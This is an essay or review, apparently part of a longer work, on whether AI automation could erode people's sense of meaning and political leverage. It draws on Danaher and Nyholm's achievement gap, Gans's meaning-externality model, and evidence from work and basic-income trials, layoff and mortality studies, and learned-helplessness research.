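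But people who are not the best are still needed, because the best are few and busy. The best surgeon in a country can operate on only a handful of patients a day, so other surgeons treat the rest, and their patients are grateful. The hunters' descendants were also still needed, because they went on to grow food for other people. A company, however, can run as many copies of an AI system as its computing power allows, and if running them becomes cheap enough, the second-best surgeon will have no patients left. Amodei has answered the worry about being outdone, which is mostly about pride, but not the worry about being superfluous. He partly concedes this when he adds that society must stop tying self-worth to economic value.

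Lederman can't argue himself out of the fear, shared by the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. At present Lederman understands enough science and art to feel part of a joint human effort. People who couldn't understand important projects would lose that feeling of being part of them, and they couldn't help direct them, however cheerful they were. In that case the loss of meaning would accompany disempowerment but not cause it, because both would result from not understanding the projects.

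### Achievement gaps

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation tends to weaken three of the four things that determine whether an achievement gives meaning. Those three are the value of what a person produces, how far the person caused it, and how much effort and commitment they put in. The fourth is whether they did it voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm say there is an "achievement gap" where people used to be able to achieve something in their work and no longer can. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out their argument before criticising it.

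The translator might have experienced this well before she lost her job. Suppose her agency had asked her to correct machine translations instead of writing her own. The manuals would have been as accurate as before, but the machine would have produced most of the wording, and correcting it would have taken little of the effort she once put into a difficult manual. How bad this is depends on the role she is left with. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish people who supervise a machine from those who maintain it and those who follow its instructions, such as a warehouse worker who collects goods along a route chosen by an algorithm.

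Scripter finds the argument ambiguous. It might mean only that some achievements will disappear, which is plausible but not very worrying if others replace them. Or it might mean that work as a whole will offer fewer chances to achieve anything. This stronger version also requires that automation destroy more opportunities for achievement than it creates, and he doesn't think Danaher and Nyholm have established that. Automation can also bring gains, which he calls achievement spread and achievement swaps. A small charity might use AI to publish in forty languages, and whoever organised that would have achieved something previously out of reach.

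He is right that the premise is missing, and only evidence about real jobs can supply it. There are two reasons to doubt that the gains will cancel the losses. First, new tasks help only while people are still needed for them, and a system that improves every few months may take those over too. Second, the gains and losses can fall on different people. The charity's organiser may be a 25-year-old man who never translated a page, and his success doesn't give the translator anything to be proud of.

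Scripter also thinks the warehouse is an odd example, since collecting parcels was never much of an achievement. He agrees that something is wrong there, but he calls it an "autonomy gap" because the worker has become subservient to the machine. This gap bears more directly on disempowerment, because a worker who only follows instructions has already lost any say in how the warehouse is run, while one who merely achieves less may still argue with the manager about it. The argument also covers only the meaning people get from paid work, and Scripter notes, citing the economist Daniel Susskind, that there is no agreement on how closely work and meaning are linked.

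### Losing meaning while keeping the job

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a machine can make a job less meaningful even if no employer uses the machine. In his model, workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. When a machine could do the task, the work is just as useful, but their performance makes less difference because the work would get done without them.

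SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blogger's account of the model, explains this reduction through what Gans calls the perceived fallback, the value a worker believes would exist if they didn't do the task themselves. A nurse who thinks her patients would otherwise go without care has a low fallback, so she believes she makes a large difference. Once she learns that a machine could care for them equally well, the fallback rises and she believes she makes less difference, although her work hasn't changed.

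A simplified example with invented numbers shows what follows. A worker could earn 60 in a job that means nothing to her. She accepts 50 for a job she finds meaningful, so the meaning is worth 10 to her. Of this, 3 comes from producing something useful and 7 from the difference she makes. The wage she requires is

required wage = 60 − (usefulness + personal difference) = 60 − (3 + 7) = 50.

A machine that does the same job would cost the employer 53, so the employer keeps her. Then she learns what the machine can do, and the value she puts on being different from it falls from 7 to 1. The job's meaning is now worth 4 to her, and she needs a wage of 56 to stay. The machine is now the cheaper option, although its price and abilities haven't changed. This matches Gans's finding that when wages adjust, the job costs more to fill, and a machine that couldn't compete with the original job can displace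 it.

The machine's developer can profit from the change. Suppose the machine costs 53 to supply. Before the worker's job lost its meaning, no employer would have paid more than 50, so the developer would have made a loss. Now an employer will pay up to 56, which leaves a profit of as much as 3. At that price the employer, who used to pay 50, is worse off by 6. The worker moves to the job that pays 60 and is as well off as before. Together, the three lose 3, but the developer still has a reason to go ahead. Gans also concludes that invention can be profitable even when it lowers welfare.

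Gans finds that this effect can also lead developers to automate the more meaningful, lower-paid task. For example, another job might pay 55 because it carries meaning worth 5 that a machine wouldn't reduce. If machines for both jobs cost the same to supply, a developer who ignored meaning would automate the job that pays 55, because that would seem to save more. But once the machine exists, hiring a person for the job that paid 50 costs 56, so automating that job is more profitable.

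If the wage stays fixed at 50, the job is now worth only 54 to the worker, and she would leave for the one worth 60 rather than bear the loss. She can bear a loss and still stay only if she was being paid more than it took to keep her, a surplus that economists call a rent. Gans specifies that contracts inherited from before the invention shift the loss onto existing workers "up to their rent". The table assumes that the machine costs 70, so no employer buys it.

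| Wage under the old contract | Worker's rent | Wage needed afterwards | Worker loses | Employer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 6 |
| 53 | 3 | 56 | 3 | 3 |
| 56 | 6 | 56 | 6 | 0 |

The total loss is 6 in every row, and nothing else about the job has changed. In the last row, the loss would not appear in any statistic on pay or employment.

This argument assumes that the worker has an alternative that AI hasn't devalued too. Suppose instead that her best alternative is a similar job that also pays 50 and used to carry meaning worth 10. If AI reduces the meaning of both jobs to 4, staying and leaving are each worth 54 to her. Her employer doesn't need to raise her wage, so she bears the whole loss even though she never had any rent. The employer also has no reason to buy the machine at 53, because she still costs 50. A technology that devalued most jobs at once might therefore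 make work joyless for many people rather than cause layoffs, at least until machines became cheaper.

What appears to be an earlier version of Gans's paper centers on public demonstrations, in which a developer shows off its machine before selling access to it. The demonstration lowers the value of human work, an effect Gans calls a "meaning externality", and this can create a market for the machine. He separates a machine's technical quality, which improves output, from its public salience, which only lowers the value of human work. In that version, an impressive demonstration could harm workers even if the machine didn't yet work reliably. The newer version emphasizes the capability itself. The difference matters for policy because a government could in principle restrain publicity but could hardly keep a useful capability secret.

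According to SmarterArticles, Gans points out that he counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration would correct. A nurse who learns that her patients depended on her less than she thought has lost something pleasant, but some people would rather know the truth.

In the model, lost meaning can reduce people's leverage without anyone becoming hopeless, a mechanism that the writers on lost purpose did not have. The worker who asks for 56 is behaving sensibly, but she prices herself out of a job that gave her the power to strike. This can happen only if the machine that could replace her costs between 50 and 56. If that cost fell by a tenth each year, it would pass through the range in about a year, and after that employers would replace her however meaningful she found the work. On these numbers, lost meaning only brings the loss of leverage forward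 by about a year.

### Losses that other sources do not cancel

Many philosophers reply to all such arguments that people can find meaning elsewhere. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, collects examples. The physicist Max Tegmark lists sports, hobbies, families, clubs, religious institutions and political movements. Danaher goes further and argues that work is on balance bad for people, so automation would free them for something better. He thinks the only reason people seldom find excellence, community and status in their leisure is that their jobs take up the time.

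Scripter accepts that these other sources exist and may be rich, but he objects that what people find meaningful depends on their history, the identity they have built and the society around them. They therefore can't simply exchange one source for another of equal value. The translator has spent decades learning the vocabulary of pumps and turbines. She may come to love pottery, but it won't give those decades a purpose, and her neighbours, most of whom still work, may see it as a pastime. Scripter expects AI to destroy existing sources of meaning quickly and on a large scale, which he calls "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes".

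The argument resembles what people say about bereavement. A widower's happy second marriage doesn't make up for the loss of his first wife, but he may well be as happy and purposeful as he was before. Scripter's claim that some losses can't be made up could likewise be true even if people came to report as much purpose as before, whereas the second link of the chain requires purpose itself to fall and stay low. His argument makes a slow and painful adjustment likely, but it can't show how many people fail to adjust.

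It also applies mainly to people who formed their lives around work. Scripter considers only a transitional period in which many people have lost their roles but much of the population still has jobs. Lederman expects the next generation to know how to live without work, though he doubts that he could himself. If both are right, the loss of purpose would be greatest in one or two generations and then fade, because someone born in 2040, for example, would have no career to lose.

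Lasting disempowerment would still be a danger, because those generations would be alive while people still have leverage they could exchange for rights or property. Their grandchildren might be content and still inherit whatever arrangement a discouraged generation had failed to contest. The timing of the loss therefore makes the loss-of-meaning claim more plausible than its size does, provided that this kind of grief makes people passive, though it could equally make them fight to keep what they have.

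### What could replace work

Proposed substitutes for work differ in whether they give people only something to do or also a sense that they matter to others, and in whether they would leave people with any influence.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose an "unconditional basic meaning", a counterpart to basic income that their personalised virtual worlds would provide. A doctor who treats simulated patients has something difficult to do every day and can get better at it, so she may well keep a sense of purpose. But she helps nobody, and she can believe otherwise only if she forgets that her patients aren't real. Whoever runs the worlds would also have considerable power over her, because they could change or withdraw what makes her life worth living, and she would have nothing to bargain with.

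Games do better, at least when people play them with each other. Lederman borrows from the philosopher Bernard Suits the idea that "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles" could give people purpose when no necessary obstacles remain. He prefers to call them artificial projects, since they include marathons and polar expeditions as well as chess. One reader objected that most people, unlike academics, can't find real meaning in such things. Lederman replied that academics are often the ones who get too little value from anything except their work. Neither had evidence, but Jahoda's theory gives the objection some support, because a hobby lacks the outside pressure that gets people out of the house.

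A team game can make people matter to each other again to some extent, because its rules exclude machines. If a doubles partner stays at home, the match is spoiled, and no robot may take her place. But playing gives people little political influence, since a government would hardly be affected if every chess club in the country went on strike. Clubs do need treasurers, committees and elections, so they might keep alive the habit of organising, which people could use elsewhere if they still had leverage.

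The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author consider whether people on a basic income might continue to work for structure, purpose and meaning. They think governments should encourage this if work has wider benefits, such as social connections or political stability, but conjecture that society would do better in the long run to find other ways to provide those benefits. Such jobs could still produce something useful and provide company. But by Gans's distinction, a worker who knew that a machine could take over tomorrow would get little meaning from the difference she made. She would also gain little by striking, since her employer could use the machine instead.

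Care is the substitute most likely to restore mattering. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might even give up raising their children, because a robot would teach them better and never lose its temper. Lederman doubts this, at least for small everyday needs, where the value of helping each other might outweigh doing it worse than a robot could. The doubt seems reasonable, since a child who wants her father to read to her wants him even if a robot reads better. People can be irreplaceable in this way without being good at anything. But the translator's daughter takes her questions to an AI model, which suggests that AI could more easily replace some of what parents do.

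Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* uses eighteenth-century aristocrats, especially those at court, as a precedent for a life of pure relationships. They did not work for pay or regard work as a source of meaning, and they used their connections to get land and lucrative positions. The precedent is encouraging about meaning but much less so about influence. Connections brought rewards at court because some people there had land and offices to give away, and peasants with equally loving families got no such rewards. If a few people controlled the machines, knowing one of them might be very useful, but most families would not know any of them.

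Civic life could restore mattering and preserve influence. Scripter cites Cordasco and Véliz, who propose it, along with games, as an alternative basis for pride and self-worth. AI may also outdo people at politics, as it has on the translator's water board, but a citizen's part in a decision doesn't rest only on skill. Lederman makes a similar point about philosophy, where he thinks people would still need to weigh arguments and make up their own minds even if machines found all the new arguments. A machine might predict better than any board member which pipes will burst, but prediction can't settle whether the town or the outlying farms should pay for new ones, because that depends partly on what the residents are willing to accept. If the members' own votes decided such questions, the translator would have a reason to attend.

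## Experiments that gave people work or money

Philosophical argument can't show how many comfortable people would lose purpose if nobody needed them. Studies of job loss don't settle it either, because people usually lose an income along with a role. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning people to receive work, money or neither. If work then benefits people more than the same amount of money, the difference must come from the job itself.

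### Work compared with equal pay

The cleanest comparison of work with cash comes from camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs, and many spent hours of each day idle. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. They randomly assigned camp blocks to one of three arms for eight weeks. The control arm received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey, and the cash arm received 450 taka a week for answering it. The work arm earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or 450 taka a week on average. The researchers estimate that 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

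Workers walked round their block four times each working day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. The job took about two and a half hours a day and required no reading. The researchers told workers that aid organisations would use the figures to plan services.

The main outcome was an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and locus of control (how much people feel that events in their lives depend on what they do). Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control arm. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Depression fell by 0.24 SD in the work arm, whereas a year of weekly counselling for refugee mothers in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15 SD. Life satisfaction rose in both arms, but work improved everything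 else in the index more than cash did. None of the questions were about purpose. However, a strong sense of control is close to the opposite of hopelessness, and work increased people's sense of control more than the same pay without work.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept, under rules that rewarded honest answers. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 66 per cent. About 55 per cent chose unpaid work even when they could instead have earned 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, for answering a brief survey.

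Under Jahoda's theory, these gains would come from routine, company and shared goals, but the trial offers little support for that. Workers randomly chosen to receive a calendar of their working days felt no better than those who learned their schedule week by week. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash arm, and those who had been most idle beforehand didn't gain more than the others. The clearest difference was in how people saw their place in the family. When asked to rank themselves against its most valued member, workers placed themselves 0.11 SD higher than the control arm did. People who received only cash placed themselves 0.06 SD lower than the control arm, although that drop may be due to chance.

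Men accounted for nearly all of this difference. Their ranking rose with work and fell with cash, while women's rose with both. Money, whether earned or given, also made women more confident of their right to make household decisions. Income without a job can therefore give influence to someone who had little, while making a traditional breadwinner feel less valuable.

These results concern mattering more than purpose. They also suggest that people don't have to be the best at something to benefit from doing it, since most workers mastered this job within a few weeks. But the workers had reason to believe somebody needed their figures, and the trial cannot show whether they would have gained as much if they had known a camera could do the counting.

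The workers lost their role again when the trial ended, and the researchers found no harm six weeks later. Compared with the control arm, former workers still reported better well-being, less stress and more control. This is some evidence that losing a role need not hurt. However, everyone had known from the start that the job would last two months, and nobody had built a life around it, as the translator had around her manuals.

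### A guaranteed job in Austria

Between October 2020 and March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The municipality includes Marienthal, the village that Jahoda studied in the 1930s. Participants who didn't find an ordinary job could join a new social enterprise, where they worked in childcare, gardening, carpentry and similar trades for at least the minimum wage. They could turn the job down without losing their benefits, but nobody who completed the training did.

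In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) matched 62 participants in pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start work in December 2020 and which in April 2021. They surveyed both groups in February 2021. The table shows the average answers of 21 people in the early group and 22 in the waiting group to questions about what work provides. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least that large if the programme had no effect.

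| What work provides | Early group | Waiting group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

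The clearest gains were in money and recognition. Collective purpose also improved, but in groups of this size the small gain could be due to chance. General well-being rose from 0.58 to 0.73, while depression and anxiety hardly changed. These differences understate the effect of having a job, because not everyone in the early group was working. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effect of employment was about twice as large, assuming the programme helped people only by employing them.

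Unlike the Rohingya trial, this one cannot separate the effect of having a job from the effect of the extra money. Average income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month, which may explain much of the improvement. The trial does show that people readily accept jobs that a public body has created for their benefit, and that they can gain recognition from those jobs. Some participants proposed their own projects, such as a furniture renovation workshop.

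Everyone had a place in the programme by April 2021, so for longer-term results Kasy and Lehner compared the participants with long-term unemployed people in three other towns. A year after the first survey, participants still scored higher on the measure of what work provides (0.65 against 0.52). Over three and a half years, they also spent more days in jobs that the programme did not subsidise (198 against 169) and in self-employment (17 against 8). If this comparison is fair, having a job led people to work more outside the programme. But the towns were not chosen at random, and only 30 per cent of the people approached there in 2022 answered the survey.

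Before they started work, people in the waiting group reported higher social status than people in the other towns (0.61 against 0.50). Kasy and Lehner interpret this as an effect of anticipation, although the group had also just begun its training. If they are right, expecting a role can raise people's sense of their own status, and expecting to lose one might lower it. The loss-of-meaning claim depends on such an effect if people are to become discouraged while they still have leverage.

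### Money without work

Finland's basic income trial changed the conditions attached to money more than the amount. In 2017 and 2018, 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58 received €560 a month in place of an unemployment benefit of the same size. They didn't have to look for work, and they kept the full payment if they found it. About 173,000 people on the ordinary benefit were the control group. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues report in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* that recipients who stayed unemployed had about as much income as the control group. The trial therefore tested what happens when the state stops supervising people who have no job.

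Recipients reported better mental health. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025), in *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health*, reanalysed a survey from the end of the trial and found that 16 per cent of recipients had poor mental health, compared with 24 per cent of the control group. However, only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group had answered, and contented recipients may have been more willing to take part. Salokangas and colleagues avoided this problem by using official registers, which cover nearly everyone, and found smaller effects. The share of people who bought psychiatric medication fell by 1.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 20 per cent, and the share who had psychiatric primary care fell by 1.5 points. Neither difference was statistically significant after the payments stopped.

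The survey also covered something close to hopelessness. Among recipients, 58 per cent had high confidence in their own future, against 46 per cent of the control group, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Basic income made Finns happier*. Some 29 per cent of recipients felt they had good opportunities to influence their own situation, against 23 per cent of the control group. The survey's poor response affects these figures too. They suggest that people can gain a sense of control without gaining a role, simply because officials make fewer demands of them.

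The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) reports that recipients worked about six days more over a year than the control group. A law that tightened the rules on unemployment benefits during that year may account for some of the difference. Interviews with 81 recipients suggested that the effects varied. Some people took up voluntary work or cared for relatives, but most of the extra activity came from people who had already been active. The payment didn't seem to solve the problems of those who had been in difficulty beforehand.

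Recipients' turnout in municipal elections also rose by about 3 percentage points, mostly among people who had been on the margin between voting and staying at home, and a difference remained in national elections after the payments had ended. These unemployed people became more secure and voted more, whereas the loss-of-meaning claim predicts that secure people without a role will withdraw from politics. They may have voted more because the state had begun to treat them with more trust, and a dividend from automated firms might not have that effect.

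Other trials have had mixed results. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries*, a systematic review, combines the Finnish results with those from Stockton, California, and reports a reduction in mental distress of 0.25 standard deviations. A Dutch trial found no significant effect on mental health. In the Canadian town of Dauphin, where a guaranteed income was available to the whole community in the 1970s, hospital stays for mental health problems fell by 16 per cent.

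In the largest recent American trial, cash payments improved mental health only briefly. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year among those who received the larger sum. By the second year the improvement had gone, and the researchers could rule out even very small gains in mental health. A trial that ended after twelve months would have missed this and made the payments look much more effective.

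By the end of the trial, recipients had returned to the control group's level on these measures. They might have fallen below it if an income without the need to work drained people of purpose, but this is a weak test because few of them stopped working. The share with a job was about 2 percentage points lower than in the control group, and recipients worked a little over an hour less per week, spending most of the time gained on leisure. A German trial, which reported its results in 2025, paid more than a hundred people €1,200 a month for three years. It found that they worked no fewer hours and were more satisfied with their lives. Most of them had jobs when the trial began and kept them, so it also tested the effect of receiving money in addition to a job.

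### Lottery winners

Lotteries give some people much larger sums than any trial could afford, and the winners keep the money for good. Salokangas and colleagues cite several lottery studies as evidence that economic security improves mental health. In one of these, Gardner and Oswald found that the mental well-being of British people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 had improved two years later. In Sweden, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed players five to twenty-two years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. Large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, but had much smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

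This resembles the result in the refugee camps, where cash improved people's satisfaction with life but did little for the rest of the index. In both cases, money affected how people judged their lives more than how they felt from day to day. Neither study measured meaning, so they can't show whether it fell. But they give a reason to doubt that a generous dividend would improve people's state of mind as much as their ratings of their lives.

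Swedish lottery winners also reduced their earnings only modestly, and their behavior is better evidence than surveys asking people what they would do with a fortune. Most winners evidently wanted something from their jobs besides the pay, or at least saw no reason to leave. But they could choose whether to work, and a winner who quits because she is tired of her job, and could be hired again, has not learned that nobody needs her.

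### Learned helplessness and learned control

Money and work both seem to help people partly by giving them a sense of control. The best-known experiments on lack of control began in the 1960s, when the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs. One group could stop the shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first but could not stop them. A third group received no shocks. The next day, the researchers put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs from the first and third groups soon learned to jump. Most dogs from the second group lay down and endured the shocks.

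Since both groups had suffered equally, pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that their actions had no effect, and still expected this when it was no longer true. They called this learned helplessness. Later experiments found similar effects in people. For example, students who had been unable to stop a loud noise were slower to learn to stop a later one that they could control.

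In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed the central part of their theory. Decades of research on rats had convinced them that passivity is the brain's default response to prolonged unpleasant events, not a learned one. This response depends on a cluster of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. Animals learn instead that they have control, which a region at the front of the brain detects, and that region then suppresses the default response. When experimenters shut the region down, rats that could stop the shocks later behaved as if they had been helpless, and when they activated it, rats that had no control later behaved as if they had had it.

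Under the original theory, the loss-of-meaning claim has to assume that AI would make people fail repeatedly, until they learned that nothing they did mattered. If the revised theory is right, people could become passive during prolonged hardship because they had too few experiences of control. In the threshold model, a public's belief in its influence (h) would then depend on how often its members had seen their own actions work. A child whose AI tutor solves every difficulty before she can try might lack such experiences even if she has never failed at anything.

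Seligman and Maier found that dogs that had earlier been able to stop shocks were much less likely to become passive when they later met shocks they could not stop. This complicates the earlier argument that the loss of purpose would be greatest among people who had built their lives around work. By analogy, the translator's long career may protect her against hopelessness even though it makes her loss more painful. Her grandchildren would have less to grieve for but might be less inclined to resist.

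Seligman and Maier cured the passive dogs by dragging them across the barrier on a leash, often many times, until the dogs began to jump by themselves. If people respond similarly, telling them that their votes count would probably do less than giving them decisions that visibly depend on their votes.

Other features of these experiments limit how far they apply to AI. The default response follows prolonged distress, and living on a generous public dividend is not comparable to receiving electric shocks. The translator who has been outdone is not helpless in the same sense either, because she still controls whether her translation is good and has lost only its effect on other people. About a third of the dogs that could not stop the shocks never became passive, and after a single session the effect usually wore off within a few days. The experiments on people mostly involved students, lasted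 an hour or so, and used noises or puzzles with no lasting consequences. Politics also differs from the experiments because influence is shared, and a citizen can seldom trace a result to her own vote.

### The distance from a society that needs nobody

Most of these trials involved people who were poor, unemployed or both, so relief from hardship may hide any effect on purpose, and richer people might respond very differently to extra money. But the refugee camps resembled a world without work in that not working was normal there. If people felt useless only because their neighbours had jobs, work should have made little difference in the camps, but it helped considerably. This is a reason to doubt that the harm would disappear once everyone is idle, although most of these refugees could remember having worked.

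The programmes were also temporary, and the participants knew it. Someone who expects to look for a job again in two years has good reason to maintain her skills, contacts and daily routine. A permanent income might have larger effects in either direction. People might gradually organise their lives around something other than work, as Keynes hoped, or they might stop preparing for jobs they never expected to have again. Lottery prizes come closer to a permanent income, but they leave the winner's skills as valuable as before.

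A more serious limitation is that every recipient lived in a society that depended on human work. The Finnish state still needed taxpayers and the Austrian municipality still needed carpenters. In the threshold model, the trials could change what people believed about their influence (h) or how readily they took part, but they did not change the public's leverage (L). They therefore cannot test the case in which hopelessness and a real loss of leverage reinforce each other.

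None of these trials took away a role that people had held for years while leaving their pay untouched. Doing that for research would be hard to justify. But researchers could test part of the idea without taking away anyone's job. They could choose some workers at random, show them truthfully that a machine can already do their work, and track their sense of purpose and their attendance at union or staff meetings for a year. Gans's model predicts that the work would mean less to them. The trial could test for the first time whether they would also stop attending meetings.

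## What long-term studies show about losing paid work

Employers often lay off long-serving workers, sometimes thousands at once, and researchers can follow those workers for decades through official records. The workers usually lose their pay along with their jobs, but researchers can still see how much harm follows and who escapes it, which helps show whether the harm would persist if nobody worked.

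### Unemployment and mental health

Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed the same people over time. On average, unemployed people were 0.51 standard deviations more distressed than employed people, and 34 per cent of them had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. Men and manual workers suffered more than women and office workers. The harm was also greater in countries that were poorer, more unequal or less generous to the unemployed, which suggests that a public dividend would prevent some of it.

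Depressed people may also be more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to find new ones, but Paul and Moser found only weak effects of this kind. Studies that followed people over time, and natural experiments in which outside events put people out of work, supported the view that unemployment causes distress, though the effect looks smaller in these studies. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mental health of people in Paul and Moser's data who moved into unemployment worsened by only 0.19 SD.

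Gedikli and colleagues pooled 29 newer longitudinal studies and found a gap in well-being of 0.32 SD. The gap was 0.76 SD for people who had been out of work for more than a year or two, or 0.53 SD when the researchers excluded two results calculated differently. Their data also suggest that unemployment and low well-being can cause each other, so people can become trapped in a cycle. Low well-being predicted later unemployment more strongly than the reverse. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and some of the correlations behind them come from only a handful of studies. If they are right, hopelessness can be both a cause and a result of losing a role, even in one person's life.

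*Unemployment and health* (Picchio and Ubaldi, 2023), the newest of these meta-analyses, found the smallest harm. It combined 327 results from 65 articles and found an average correlation of about −0.03 between unemployment and health, with stronger effects on mental health and well-being than on physical health. The correlation is small partly because few people in most samples are unemployed. If one person in twenty is out of work, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 SD in health between people with and without work. On the same assumption, the correlation was −0.05 (about 0.23 SD) in studies that adjusted only for differences the researchers could observe, and −0.01 (less than 0.05 SD) in studies that used stricter methods to isolate cause and effect.

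Picchio and Ubaldi also found less harm when people lost their jobs for outside reasons, such as a plant closure. The most obvious explanation is that closures affect healthy and unhealthy workers alike, so studies of closures avoid counting earlier illness as an effect of unemployment. Closures may also be easier to bear, because nobody thinks a worker is lazy or incompetent when the whole plant has shut. If so, losing a job to a machine that has replaced everyone in the trade might hurt less than being dismissed alone.

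Insecure work may do some of the same damage as unemployment. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish cohort study, found no statistically significant difference in psychiatric treatment between people on fixed-term contracts and unemployed people. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result raises the possibility that AI could harm people's mental health by making their jobs less secure, while they still have the leverage that comes with having a job.

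### Deaths after mass layoffs

People who feel low may describe everything in their lives more darkly on questionnaires, a problem that death records avoid. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce in the following year was at least 30 per cent below its peak. In the year after displacement, death rates among these men were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. Twenty years later, they were still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose 12 to 18 months of life.

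Sullivan and von Wachter checked whether firms had dismissed their least healthy workers first by comparing whole firms, counting the men who stayed together with those who left. The results were consistent with their main finding, so job loss itself probably caused the extra deaths, though not necessarily through lost purpose. The long-run earnings of the men who lost their jobs fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Based on the relationship between earnings and death rates, that fall could account for 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 per cent. Lost purpose may have mattered more in the first years, when the increase was largest, but too many things changed at once for the researchers to separate the causes.

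Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age showed little increase in mortality. They had fewer years of earnings to lose, and people may have regarded them as retired rather than unemployed.

European results are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths among men for up to four years after a closure, and a Finnish one that found none. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* reports that closures raised older men's risk of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, with evidence that stress and lifestyle changes were responsible. European workers often have universal health insurance and usually lose less income than Americans do. The Finnish result suggests that a society that kept paying people could avoid much of the physical harm, since these protections should make little difference if lost purpose were the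 main cause of death. Pennsylvania was also in a severe recession at the time, which may have made the effect there unusually large.

### Deaths of despair and the supply of drugs

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton drew attention to a rise in US deaths from drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol-related liver disease, which they came to call "deaths of despair". In later work they argued that the cause was disadvantage that accumulates over a lifetime. In their account, as secure jobs for people without a degree disappeared, so did much of the life built around those jobs, including marriage and community. This closely resembles the loss-of-meaning claim, because it describes a large group of people losing their role and their hope together.

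The rival explanation is that drugs became easier to get. Doctors prescribed opioid painkillers much more freely from the late 1990s, and heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl followed. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022) compared American states by how heavily the maker of OxyContin marketed the drug there. Five states required doctors to use special triplicate prescription forms, and the company concentrated its marketing elsewhere. Overdose deaths then rose much more slowly in those five states, although people there presumably felt despair too. Western European countries also lost a great many factory jobs, but their overdose deaths rose far less than America's.

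Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, studied 112 manufacturing counties between 1999 and 2016. A car plant closed within commuting distance of 29 of them, while the local plants stayed open in the other 83. Opioid deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before the closures. Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than if they had followed the same trend as the other counties. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among older white men.

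Many of the younger men were probably too young to have had a long career at the plant, though death certificates don't record who had worked there. If young men suffered most, the cause may have been losing the prospect of a job as much as losing a job. Atheendar Venkataramani, who led the study, told the World Economic Forum in *When auto assembly plants close, opioid deaths rise* (2020) that closures can affect how people see their future. That is close to hopelessness, though the study did not measure it.

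Pierce and Schott (2018), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, examined a different shock: in October 2000, the US Congress permanently guaranteed low tariffs on Chinese goods, which it had previously renewed each year. The threat of much higher tariffs had shielded industries in some counties, and these counties now faced more competition. A county three-quarters of the way up the ranking of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people than a county a quarter of the way up, against an average of 5 in 2000. The increase began when the policy changed, affected mainly white people of working age, and remained when the researchers accounted for state laws on opioids.

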